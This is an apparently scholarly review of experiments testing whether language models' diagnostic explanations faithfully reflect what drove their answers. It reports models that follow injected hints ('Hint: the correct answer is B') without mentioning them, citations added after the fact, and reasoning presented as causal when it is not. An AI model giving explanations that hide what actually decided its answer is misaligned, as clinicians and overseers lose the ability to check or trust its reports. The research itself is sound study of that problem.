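# Faithfulness and Auditability of Diagnostic Reasoning by Large Language Models

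## What it means for a diagnosis to be grounded, faithful and auditable

Large language models are programs that learn statistical relationships between words from very large bodies of text and use them to answer questions. Researchers now test them as diagnosticians by having them read a description of a patient, name the most likely disease and give reasons for the choice. On written cases, they do about as well as physicians or better. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which a language model outperformed physicians across clinical reasoning tasks, including second opinions on 76 emergency room cases at a Boston hospital.

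A diagnosis is grounded if something in the patient's record or in a medical source supports each claim in it. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what actually produced the answer. A diagnosis is auditable if a third party can reconstruct, check and re-run the steps that led to it. A system can have any of these properties without the others, and it can give a correct diagnosis without having any of them.

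### How a physician reaches a diagnosis

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. A clinician interviews and examines the patient, orders tests, consults colleagues, interprets the results and forms a working diagnosis. If the information does not yet explain the patient's problem, the clinician repeats the cycle. The working diagnosis usually begins as a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings (symptoms, physical signs, test results and history). New findings move conditions up or down the list. Once one or two remain, the clinician checks whether the leading candidate explains the signs and symptoms and fits the patient's circumstances. Treatment can start before the clinician is certain, and the patient's response to it is further evidence.

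In an invented case, an 81-year-old woman has been confused and has hardly eaten for two days. She has no cough or fever, and her daughter says nobody in the household has been ill. Before anyone examines her, the triage nurse types "pneumonia?" at the top of the record. The physician starts with a wider list: a urinary infection, pneumonia, a stroke, or a side effect of a new sleeping pill. The patient is breathing 28 times a minute, and the physician hears crackles at the base of her right lung. A urine test is clean, a head scan shows no stroke, and a chest X-ray shows a white patch in the lower right lung. The physician diagnoses pneumonia. The lack of fever and cough is only weak evidence against it because, as the National Academies committee notes, pneumonia in older people often appears as lethargy, poor appetite or confusion.

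A finding "moves" a diagnosis by changing its probability. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients like her have pneumonia, and a physician hears crackles in 16 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80. Crackles then have a sensitivity of 80% (the share of people with the disease who show the sign) and a specificity of 90% (the share of people without the disease who do not). Of the 24 patients with crackles, 16 have pneumonia, so hearing crackles raises the probability from 20% to 67%.

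Clinicians rarely do such calculations. They often recognise a disease on sight, as with the bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease, and turn to slow analysis when the findings fit several conditions or none. Quick recognition typically fails through premature closure, which means settling on one diagnosis before ruling out the alternatives. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* identifies this as a common cause of diagnostic error. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* reports a randomised experiment in which biasing information shortened the time students spent on a case only when it came early. The nurse's "pneumonia?" is information of that sort, although it happens to be right.

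### Language models, agents and verifiers

A language model receives a prompt, which may contain a whole patient record, and writes its reply one word fragment at a time. Its chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before or alongside its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model writes that the third side is needed, calculates it as 13 cm using Pythagoras' theorem, and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. For the invented patient, the steps might go from confusion to a list of causes, then to the crackles and the X-ray, then to pneumonia.

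Such text reads like a record of thinking, and many researchers treat it as one. Barez and colleagues found 35 papers on medical AI among 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 14 of the 35, a central claim depended on the chain accurately describing the model's workings, although experiments had already shown that chains of thought can mislead.

An agent is a language model that takes steps, such as requesting tests or searching sources, before it answers. In a multi-agent pipeline, several model instances with different roles or tools contribute to one diagnosis. A verifier is a component that checks a proposed diagnosis or reasoning step against evidence, guidelines or rules. The verifier in *VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes, compares each extracted finding with the full note. It also searches the note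 when the extracting model has answered "No", because a lack of cited evidence does not prove that the symptom is absent. A further check covers clinical validity, since a finding can match the note and still be medically wrong.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Most of this literature relies on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which drew on earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it faithfully reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers were confusing the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the program made the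 prediction. They thought this might be the worst case, because the judge would have good reason to trust the explanation.

Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusions bear directly on medicine. First, human raters cannot measure faithfulness. A physician who finds an explanation sound has measured its plausibility. Second, an improvement in users' decisions does not show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, but the highlights would not show how the program worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

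Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. The stated steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every decisive factor, and they must follow sound standards of reasoning. An explanation that cites the patient's crackles but omits the nurse's note fails the completeness condition if the note was decisive. Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions, as the paper partly concedes, because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

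Published work does not use these words consistently, and some measures of grounding are called "faithfulness". *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines "faithfulness" as the share of correct answers that the evidence supports. The "event faithfulness" score in *DiagTrace* (2026), a benchmark of clinical decision making, measures agreement with the source text.

### Four questions about one patient

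A physician who calls a system's reasoning opaque may be asking any of four questions. Suppose a language model has read the 81-year-old's record and answered "pneumonia", with a paragraph of reasons and a link to a guideline.

A diagnosis is grounded if the findings it cites are in the record, which has to be checked line by line. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) uses a model to label each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by a summary that the treating clinician wrote. A plausible claim that is missing from the summary counts as not addressed. For example, the claim that a confused elderly patient had inhaled food would be plausible but ungrounded if the summary didn't mention it. A claim that turns the clinician's suspicion into a certainty counts as contradicted.

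One test of a diagnosis is whether the cited sources support its claims. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judging model compares a claim with the guideline passage quoted for it and decides whether the passage supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts it. The model may not use outside knowledge. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that the source must exist and must suit the case. For example, a guideline on pneumonia in children could support a sentence word for word but be of little use for an adult patient.

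Reading a model's explanation cannot establish whether a finding affected the diagnosis, so researchers change the input and observe the output. Ablation means removing one element (a finding, a concept, a system component) to see if the result changes. Hint injection means adding a cue to the prompt to see if the model follows it and if its explanation mentions the cue's influence. Neither test examines the model's internal workings, and ablation has a known weakness. If a researcher deletes the crackles from a case and the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored them, or the X-ray may have been enough without them. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) raises the same objection to deleting single reasoning steps.

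Cited sources, like cited findings, need to be tested for whether they influenced the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that answers from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attaches a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the document played no part in the answer. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the work with smaller models and a stricter control. They copied four words of a model's own answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asked again. On three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, the untuned model switched its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims, although the original source was still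 available. None of these questions were medical, so the rates may not carry over to diagnosis.

A diagnosis is easier to audit if a reviewer can re-run its steps. Hospitals hold conferences on missed diagnoses, where clinicians ask what was known at each point and why someone did or did not order a test. Bao and colleagues want to make the same review possible for machines. Their system logs each question, the patient information available at that moment, the probability of every option and the rule that turned probabilities into an action, so a reviewer can remove one result and repeat the work-up. Logged probabilities are easier to interpret if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the answers prove right. A saved conversation is much less useful for this kind of review. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* points out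 that the same prompt can produce different outputs, and that commercial web interfaces hide settings that affect them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a wider standard, a chronological and tamper-evident record that also covers data versions, configurations and approvals.

A model can pass one of the four tests and fail the other three, as it does in each of the following cases, where it correctly diagnoses pneumonia.

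- The model cites the crackles, which are in the record. The guideline page that it links to covers antibiotic doses. Deleting the crackles changes nothing, while deleting the nurse's "pneumonia?" turns the answer into a urinary infection. The hospital has kept only the final paragraph, so nobody there can repeat the step.
- The model cites a fever of 38.9 °C and quotes a textbook sentence listing fever among the signs of pneumonia. The source supports the claim, but the patient has no fever. When the developer strikes the fever from the model's reasoning, the answer stays the same. The developer then retires the model without keeping a copy.
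- The model cites recent illness in the household. It has misread the daughter's statement, and its source is about stomach infections. Yet the statement did move the diagnosis, because the answer changed when the developer removed it. Here too the developer has since retired the model.
- The system has logged everything, and a reviewer gets the same output on every run. The explanation again rests on the imaginary fever and an irrelevant page, and the re-runs show that the nurse's guess decided the matter.

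*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) reports a real counterpart to the household example. In some cases, the statement that a patient had not travelled recently raised a model's support for a diagnosis of asthma attack.

### Why accuracy settles none of the four

An accuracy score compares final answers with known diagnoses, so all four versions of the pneumonia case would earn full marks. But a model that relied on the triage note could fail on the next patient, whose note may be wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) compares such a model to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in examinations until a case depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing.

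Tamo and colleagues measured how often correct answers lack support. They used MIMIC-IV, a public, de-identified database of hospital records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and sorted cardiac diagnoses by whether they were correct and whether the evidence supported the reasoning. They called a correct diagnosis with contradicted reasoning a "lucky guess". Before any extra training, lucky guesses made up between 6% and 26% of the diagnoses from eight models. An automated text classifier flagged the contradictions, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. A correct diagnosis can also follow unsafe decisions. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed cardiology admissions day by day, and 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision with moderate or severe potential for harm.

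A correlation between scores for diagnosis and clinical reasoning is weak evidence against superficial pattern matching. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 across ten models and 3,033 combinations of case and model, and concludes that this rules out such pattern matching. But to get a high reasoning score, a model had only to refer to the relevant patient data and match the reasoning of an expert panel. A model that guessed "pneumonia" from the nurse's note and then wrote the explanation any physician would give for pneumonia would score well on both diagnosis and reasoning.

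Jiang and colleagues point out that checklists can verify what a model has stated but cannot show why it stated it. Different kinds of study therefore answer different questions. Several use retrospective records, meaning the stored notes, tests and diagnoses of patients already treated.

| Kind of study | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing each claim or reasoning step with the record, a source or an expert's reasoning | Whether the finding is in the record and whether the source supports the claim | Whether either one influenced the answer |
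| Altering the input and asking again | Whether a finding moved the diagnosis | How the model computed the answer internally |
| Re-running a logged work-up | Whether a reviewer can repeat a step, and which results changed it | Whether the step was good medicine |
| Testing on retrospective records | Whether a system copes with real hospital notes | What a test that nobody ordered would have shown |
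| Reading wrong answers closely | Where the written reasoning departs from the record or from medical knowledge | Whether that departure caused the error |
| Running trials with physicians | Whether an explanation changes what physicians decide | Whether the explanation was faithful |

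## Experiments that test whether the stated reasons drive the answer

Researchers first tested stated reasons on general questions, and medical studies later borrowed the methods. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on a new question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for B and never mentioned the pattern in the examples.

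In 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered the chain of thought while keeping the question the same. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake, it probably did not depend on that part of the reasoning. Young (2026) writes in *Lie to Me* that the key finding of Lanham and colleagues was that this dependence varied greatly from task to task. Young also describes a 2025 study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

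Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, describe the problem with three variables: the question (Z), the written reasoning (X) and the answer (Y). In a faithful process, the question affects the answer only through the reasoning (Z → X → Y). But an ordinary language model can read the question while it writes its answer, so the question may also affect the answer directly (Z → Y). Turpin and colleagues changed Z, while Lanham and colleagues changed X. The two main medical studies also change Z, so they can show that a finding affected the answer, but not that it did so through the written reasoning.

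### Redacting the findings that a model quotes

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all commercial models, on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to contain a reason and an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction marker, asked again, and counted the step as causal if the answer changed.

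One question describes a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large, microbe-filled cavities. The right answer is Chédiak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The model quoted the infections, the skin and hair, and the blood cells, so the researchers had three passages to redact.

Jiang and colleagues describe this method as redacting reasoning steps, but the published prompts show that it removes findings from the question. It can also leave a finding partly in place. In one question, the researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" but kept the boy's several hospital stays for bacterial infections in the next sentence. An unchanged answer in that case is very weak evidence about whether the model used the infections.

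Afolabi and colleagues also calculated a damage rate and a rescue rate. The damage rate is the average share of redactions that led to a wrong answer, among questions the model had first answered correctly. The rescue rate is the average share that led to a correct answer, among questions it had first answered wrongly.

| Model | Correct before redaction | Steps that changed the answer | Damage rate | Rescue rate |
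|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 of 100 | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 of 100 | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 of 100 | 11% | 9% | 22% |

Redaction did more harm than good in all three models, as one would expect if the quoted findings had some influence. The researchers concluded the opposite because the rescue rate was higher than the damage rate for every model, and they took this as likely evidence of unfaithful explanations. But the two rates cover very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT's damage rate applies to the 92 questions it answered correctly, and its rescue rate to only the 8 it got wrong. Out of 100 questions, a typical redaction therefore spoiled about 4.6 correct answers (5% of 92) and repaired about 2.5 wrong ones (31% of 8). The same calculation gives 9.5 spoiled and 2.0 repaired for Claude, and 8.0 and 2.4 for Gemini.

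The accuracy figures agree with this. Accuracy fell by 2 points for ChatGPT, 8 for Claude and 5 for Gemini. (The paper's text gives Claude's loss as 1 point, but its table gives 8, which is the figure that fits the damage and rescue rates.)

The finding that only about 10% of steps were causal is more reliable as a description, but Afolabi and colleagues call it a lower bound because redacting one step at a time cannot detect steps that work together. They also could not fully rule out an effect of the redaction marker itself, although they cite earlier experiments in which redaction had much the same effect as other ways of masking text. Jiang and colleagues consider this experiment the closest existing clinical test of faithfulness. They note that it was small and used only multiple-choice questions, and recommend extending the design to free-text differential diagnoses.

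### Answer positions and hints

Afolabi and colleagues repeated the position experiment with the same 100 questions. They showed each model three worked examples with the correct answer at B, then a question whose correct answer was somewhere else. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases, and none of the explanations mentioned position. This omission is not evidence of unfaithfulness, because position had little effect on the answers. The researchers suggest that newer models may be less prone to this bias than those of 2023, or that the examination questions may be too easy to reveal it.

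Gemini's results were less stable than the overall summary implies. It answered 87% of questions correctly in the control condition, 80% when the correct answer was at B, and 97% when it was elsewhere. A bias towards B would produce the opposite pattern. Gemini may have avoided B after seeing it three times in a row, which would also be an effect of position, but the paper does not examine this.

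Hints had a much larger effect. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT gave the hinted answer in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy fell from 91% to 26% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 20% for Claude and from 87% to 13% for Gemini.

A text-matching program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint". It found none in ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations, but 51 in Claude's 100 explanations of answers given after a wrong hint. The program could miss subtle references, so the true rates of mention may be somewhat higher. Claude followed the hint in about 80% of cases whether or not its explanation mentioned it.

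Claude's explanations never mentioned a correct hint, but this was mostly harmless because correct hints changed only 11 of its 100 answers. Young cites a similar asymmetry in Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These hints were unusually blunt. A model trained to follow instructions may treat a line in the prompt as something the user wants it to accept, and Afolabi and colleagues concede that this compliance may be unsurprising. But a model could adopt the triage nurse's "pneumonia?" in the same way and then write an explanation that cites only the crackles and the X-ray.

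### Removing the concepts that a model cites

Bolla and colleagues asked six models 150 MedQA questions. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model gave its reasoning, an answer and a short list of the clinical concepts behind the answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer:

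CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q \ c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here q is the question, m is the model, and C is the set of concepts the model cited. A(q) is the answer to the full question, and A(q \ c) is the answer to the question without concept c. The score is 0 if removing a cited concept never changes the answer and 1 if it always does.

The worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium early in the pregnancy and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini was asked what doctors would most likely find on further evaluation. It chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, reasoning that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can impair the parathyroid glands. It cited five concepts: the physical malformations, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism.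 Removing the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or hypoparathyroidism changed the answer, but removing either of the other two did not, so the score was 3/5, or 0.60.

Across all models and questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time on average. The average was lowest for MiniMax, at 13%, and highest for the DeepSeek model, at 33%. Concepts the researchers classed as symptoms were causal in 19.2% of cases, compared with 31.8% for anatomical concepts.

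The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues call this the "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. They also asked each question ten times and found that models scored lower on the questions they answered more consistently. The correlation was −0.466, and it was negative in all six models.

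They also conclude that models can give the same answer while citing different reasons. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared, on average, only 8.8% of their cited concepts (shared concepts divided by all distinct concepts on the two lists). MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers and shared about 9% of concepts.

The paper's own figures undermine this conclusion. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists shared only 3% to 13% of concepts between runs, with an average of about 7% across the six models. The 8.8% overlap between different models is therefore about the same as a single model's overlap with itself. Wording may partly explain the low overlap, since a strict comparison would count "cardiac anomalies" and "heart defect" as different concepts. Whatever the cause, 8.8% cannot show that two models have different reasons unless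 a single model reliably scores much higher against itself.

### Redundant evidence

Both studies treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the model did not use the missing finding, but the remaining evidence may have been enough to support the same answer.

Suppose a program diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient's score exceeds 3, and crackles, rapid breathing and a white patch on the X-ray each add 2 points. A patient with all three findings scores 6. Removing any one finding leaves 4, so the diagnosis does not change. An explanation that listed all three findings would be completely faithful, because the program used them all, but its Causal Faithfulness Score would be 0 out of 3. Removing two findings together would lower the patient's score to 2 and change the diagnosis, which is why some other experiments remove several findings at once.

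Suppose a second patient has only crackles and rapid breathing. The total is 4, and removing either finding lowers it to 2. The same program, with an equally faithful explanation, now scores 2 out of 2. The difference comes entirely from the amount of evidence in the case.

This could also explain the correctness paradox. A textbook case with plenty of evidence is easy to answer correctly, and no single finding is essential. In a borderline case, one finding can change the answer, and the model is more likely to be wrong. Correct answers would then have lower scores than wrong ones even if every explanation were faithful.

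Redundancy can also occur inside a model. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which a model could reach the same answer by several internal routes, so when researchers blocked one, another took over. They count a step as causally relevant only if it makes a difference to the answer. This definition is defensible, but it would exclude each of the three findings in the pneumonia example, which would mislead a physician who wants to know what the program considered.

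Deletion can also cause the opposite error. Removing a phrase may make the text confusing, and that confusion may change the answer. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their score can be too high or too low for such reasons.

### Answers that change by chance

Language models often choose each word partly at random, so the same question can receive different answers. Suppose that a model answers a question with A on 80% of runs and B on 20%. The probability that two runs give different answers is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An ablation test that compares one run with a concept to one run without it would therefore make an irrelevant concept appear causal 32% of the time.

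The results also depend on which answer the model gives first. If A is correct and the model gives it first, 20% of later runs will differ. If the model gives B first, 80% will differ. Wrong answers would then have much higher Causal Faithfulness Scores than correct ones. Chance alone would also produce a damage rate of 20% and a rescue rate of 80%, so it could account for much of the pattern that Afolabi and colleagues found.

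Random variation in the model's answers could also produce the negative link between consistency and faithfulness. Even with nothing removed, questions with less consistent answers have higher expected scores: 0 if the model always gives the same answer, 0.32 if its answers split 80/20, and 0.48 if they split 60/40.

The obvious control is to ask the unedited question again and count how often the answer changes. Bolla and colleagues describe no such control for their ablation test. They measured consistency over ten runs with random sampling on, but do not say whether the ablation runs also used it. If those runs always selected the most likely next word, chance would affect the answers much less.

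Their other measurements allow a rough check. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question without changing its clinical content, then counted how often the answer changed. The third column of the table below is calculated from the second, assuming that each question's answers split two ways at the model's average rate. Because disagreement tends to be concentrated in a few questions, this figure is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

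| Model | Same answer on reruns | Changes expected from chance, at most about | Changed by harmless paraphrase | Changed by removing a cited concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 15% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 28% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 92% | 15% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 16% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 8% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 39% | 51% | 28% |

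For GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and MedGemma, removing a cited concept changed the answer clearly more often than a paraphrase did, so the cited concepts seem to have had some influence on the answer. For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, a harmless paraphrase changed the answer at least as often, so the effect of removing a concept can't be distinguished from noise.

The newborn example has a related problem, because the question mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor hypoparathyroidism. The model inferred both from the findings, and the closest text in the question is the answer option about parathyroid hormone. Bolla and colleagues say they removed each concept's explicit mention from the question, but they do not explain what they removed in these two cases. If they removed nothing, the model received the same question again and changed its answer by chance. Without these two concepts, the score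 would be 1 out of 3 instead of 3 out of 5. GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer on one of the three paraphrases of this question, so its answer was already unstable.

In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) changed or removed high-level concepts in each question. To account for chance, they asked the original and each altered version 25 times. They measured how far the distribution of answers shifted and correlated these shifts with the importance of each concept in the explanation. A score of 1 means that the explanation emphasised exactly the concepts that mattered, and −1 means that it emphasised the wrong ones. Unlike the Causal Faithfulness Score, this measure also detects influential concepts that the explanation leaves out.

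The study gives little evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. On MedQA questions without worked examples, the most accurate model had the lowest faithfulness score, which resembles the correctness paradox. GPT-4.1-mini answered 92% correctly and scored 0.169 for faithfulness, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 78% correctly and scored 0.217, and an 8-billion-parameter version answered 44% correctly and scored 0.286. However, the test used only 20 questions, and the 90% confidence intervals overlap almost completely. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini had the highest faithfulness score of the three models.

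### Editing the reasoning itself

Researchers have to edit the written reasoning to test whether it influenced the answer, because changing the patient's findings cannot show this. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They shortened chains of thought, deleted steps or replaced decisive words, then let the models continue. Accuracy barely changed, and it did not fall when the models were asked to answer without any chain of thought.

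These results suggest that the models did not need the written reasoning for these questions. They could still read the original question after each edit, so they could have answered directly from it. Most of the models were small by current standards, and the results may not apply to stronger models or harder cases.

Xu and colleagues also edited the questions. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. After clinically meaningful edits, the answer stayed the same and the chain of thought did not mention the new detail in 72.9% of cases.

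Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is usually acceptable. The main evidence of unfaithfulness is therefore what the chain of thought leaves out, and that evidence is ambiguous. If a patient's age changes from 45 to 65 and age has no bearing on the diagnosis, a careful physician might not mention it. The mountain sickness example is more troubling because the model repeated a word that was no longer in the question.

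### The same text as evidence and as the model's own reasoning

Researchers can give a model an edited chain of thought either in the prompt, as outside evidence, or at the point where the model's own reasoning would be. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, medical models that answer questions about images. Each model received 1,000 questions about X-rays and other scans. The main results come from the questions with a closed set of answers, mostly yes or no, which numbered 515 for LLaVA-Med and 521 for MedGemma.

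Each model first generated its reasoning from the scan. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in that text, such as the side of the body, the severity of a condition or whether an abnormality was present, and gave the answer that the edited reasoning implied. For example, if LLaVA-Med's reasoning described an enlarged heart, the edited version might describe a heart of normal size, and the implied answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" would change from yes to no.

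In the first condition, the researchers put the edited text in the prompt under the label "Evidence" and told the model to trust it. In the second, they put the same text inside the model's reasoning section, as if the model had written it, and let the model produce only the final answer. They counted how often the model gave the answer that the edited text implied.

LLaVA-Med changed its answer on 33.3% of eligible questions when the clinical change was made to outside evidence and on 73.5% when it was made to the model's own reasoning. For MedGemma, the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. The researchers turned off random sampling, and paraphrases with no clinical change altered at most 3.3% of answers, so neither chance nor wording explains these results.

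A researcher who used only the first method would therefore conclude that LLaVA-Med mostly ignored the reasoning, while one who used only the second would conclude that it mostly followed it. Bhowal and colleagues consider the second method the stronger causal test, because the model cannot treat the text as another person's claim.

They also varied the label on the outside evidence and dropped the instruction to trust it. When the label was "Your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer 16.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the neutral label "Evidence". Telling a model that it wrote a text evidently has a very different effect from placing the text where the model's own words would be. MedGemma showed no such effect, but it followed a senior radiologist's note slightly more often than a medical student's.

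How often the models followed an edit also depended on the kind of detail changed. When the text was in the reasoning section, LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of edits about whether something was present, but only 17.2% of edits that swapped left and right. The figures for MedGemma were 74.3% and 47.4%. Readers should therefore be most cautious about the stated side of a lesion, since it had the weakest connection to the answer.

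The high overall figures should be read with some caution. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged fewer than 11 words, and more than half of its eligible edits concerned whether something was present. In such cases the reasoning may state the answer, so the model only has to copy it. The experiment also shows only what happens after someone alters the reasoning, not how the model produced the original. A model could choose an answer from the image, write a justification to match, and still follow a different justification if a researcher inserted one.

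None of these medical experiments examined the models' internal workings. Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that traced the influence of reasoning through a model's internal representations, although researchers have done this with general questions.

### Does leaving out a hint make an explanation unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint injection tests measure something narrower than faithfulness. A model's computation involves many processes at once, and a short text can describe only some of them, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

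Three fairly small models answering general questions showed the usual result. When they switched to the answer a hint suggested, their chain of thought failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. Further tests of these supposedly unfaithful chains included replacing the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one, so the chain had some effect in those cases.

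Another test altered the model's parameters to make it "unlearn" one reasoning step. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains the researchers could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. A separate analysis found that hints could influence the answer through the chain of thought even when the chain did not mention them.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses per question to see whether more attempts would produce a chain of thought that mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava infer that some omissions come from limited space and selective reporting, while others may be real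 unfaithfulness.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they maintain that any notable degree of it is dangerous. Their completeness condition requires a chain of thought to include every decisive factor, though not every internal computation, and a hint that changes the answer is decisive almost by definition. The two sides therefore disagree less about the experiments than about whether a chain of thought must be complete to be faithful.

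In the pneumonia case, suppose the nurse's note led the model to look for signs of pneumonia, and the crackles and X-ray then led it to the answer. An explanation that cited only the crackles and X-ray would describe a real part of the process. Zaman and Srivastava could call it faithful but incomplete, while Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful. Either way, the physician can't tell from the explanation that the diagnosis might have been different without the note. The argument from multiple attempts helps little here, since a physician would normally read one explanation, not sixteen.

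Barez and colleagues also discuss a stronger defence of chains of thought, which is that a model may need to write out intermediate steps to solve difficult problems, so the text is part of the computation. They conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. This limits what the medical results can show, because Xu and colleagues found that their models answered examination questions just as well without a chain. Bolla and colleagues did find higher scores on harder questions, with MiniMax, for example, scoring 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. But there were only 23 hard questions, and chance would produce the same trend if models answered hard questions less consistently.

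More recent results suggest that how often language models fail to mention hints varies by model and type of hint. Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 general and scientific questions with six types of hint. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not predict it well. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a professor's opinion in only 53.9%.

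The measurement is uncertain. A second automated method gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same answers. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, far above the 39% that Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

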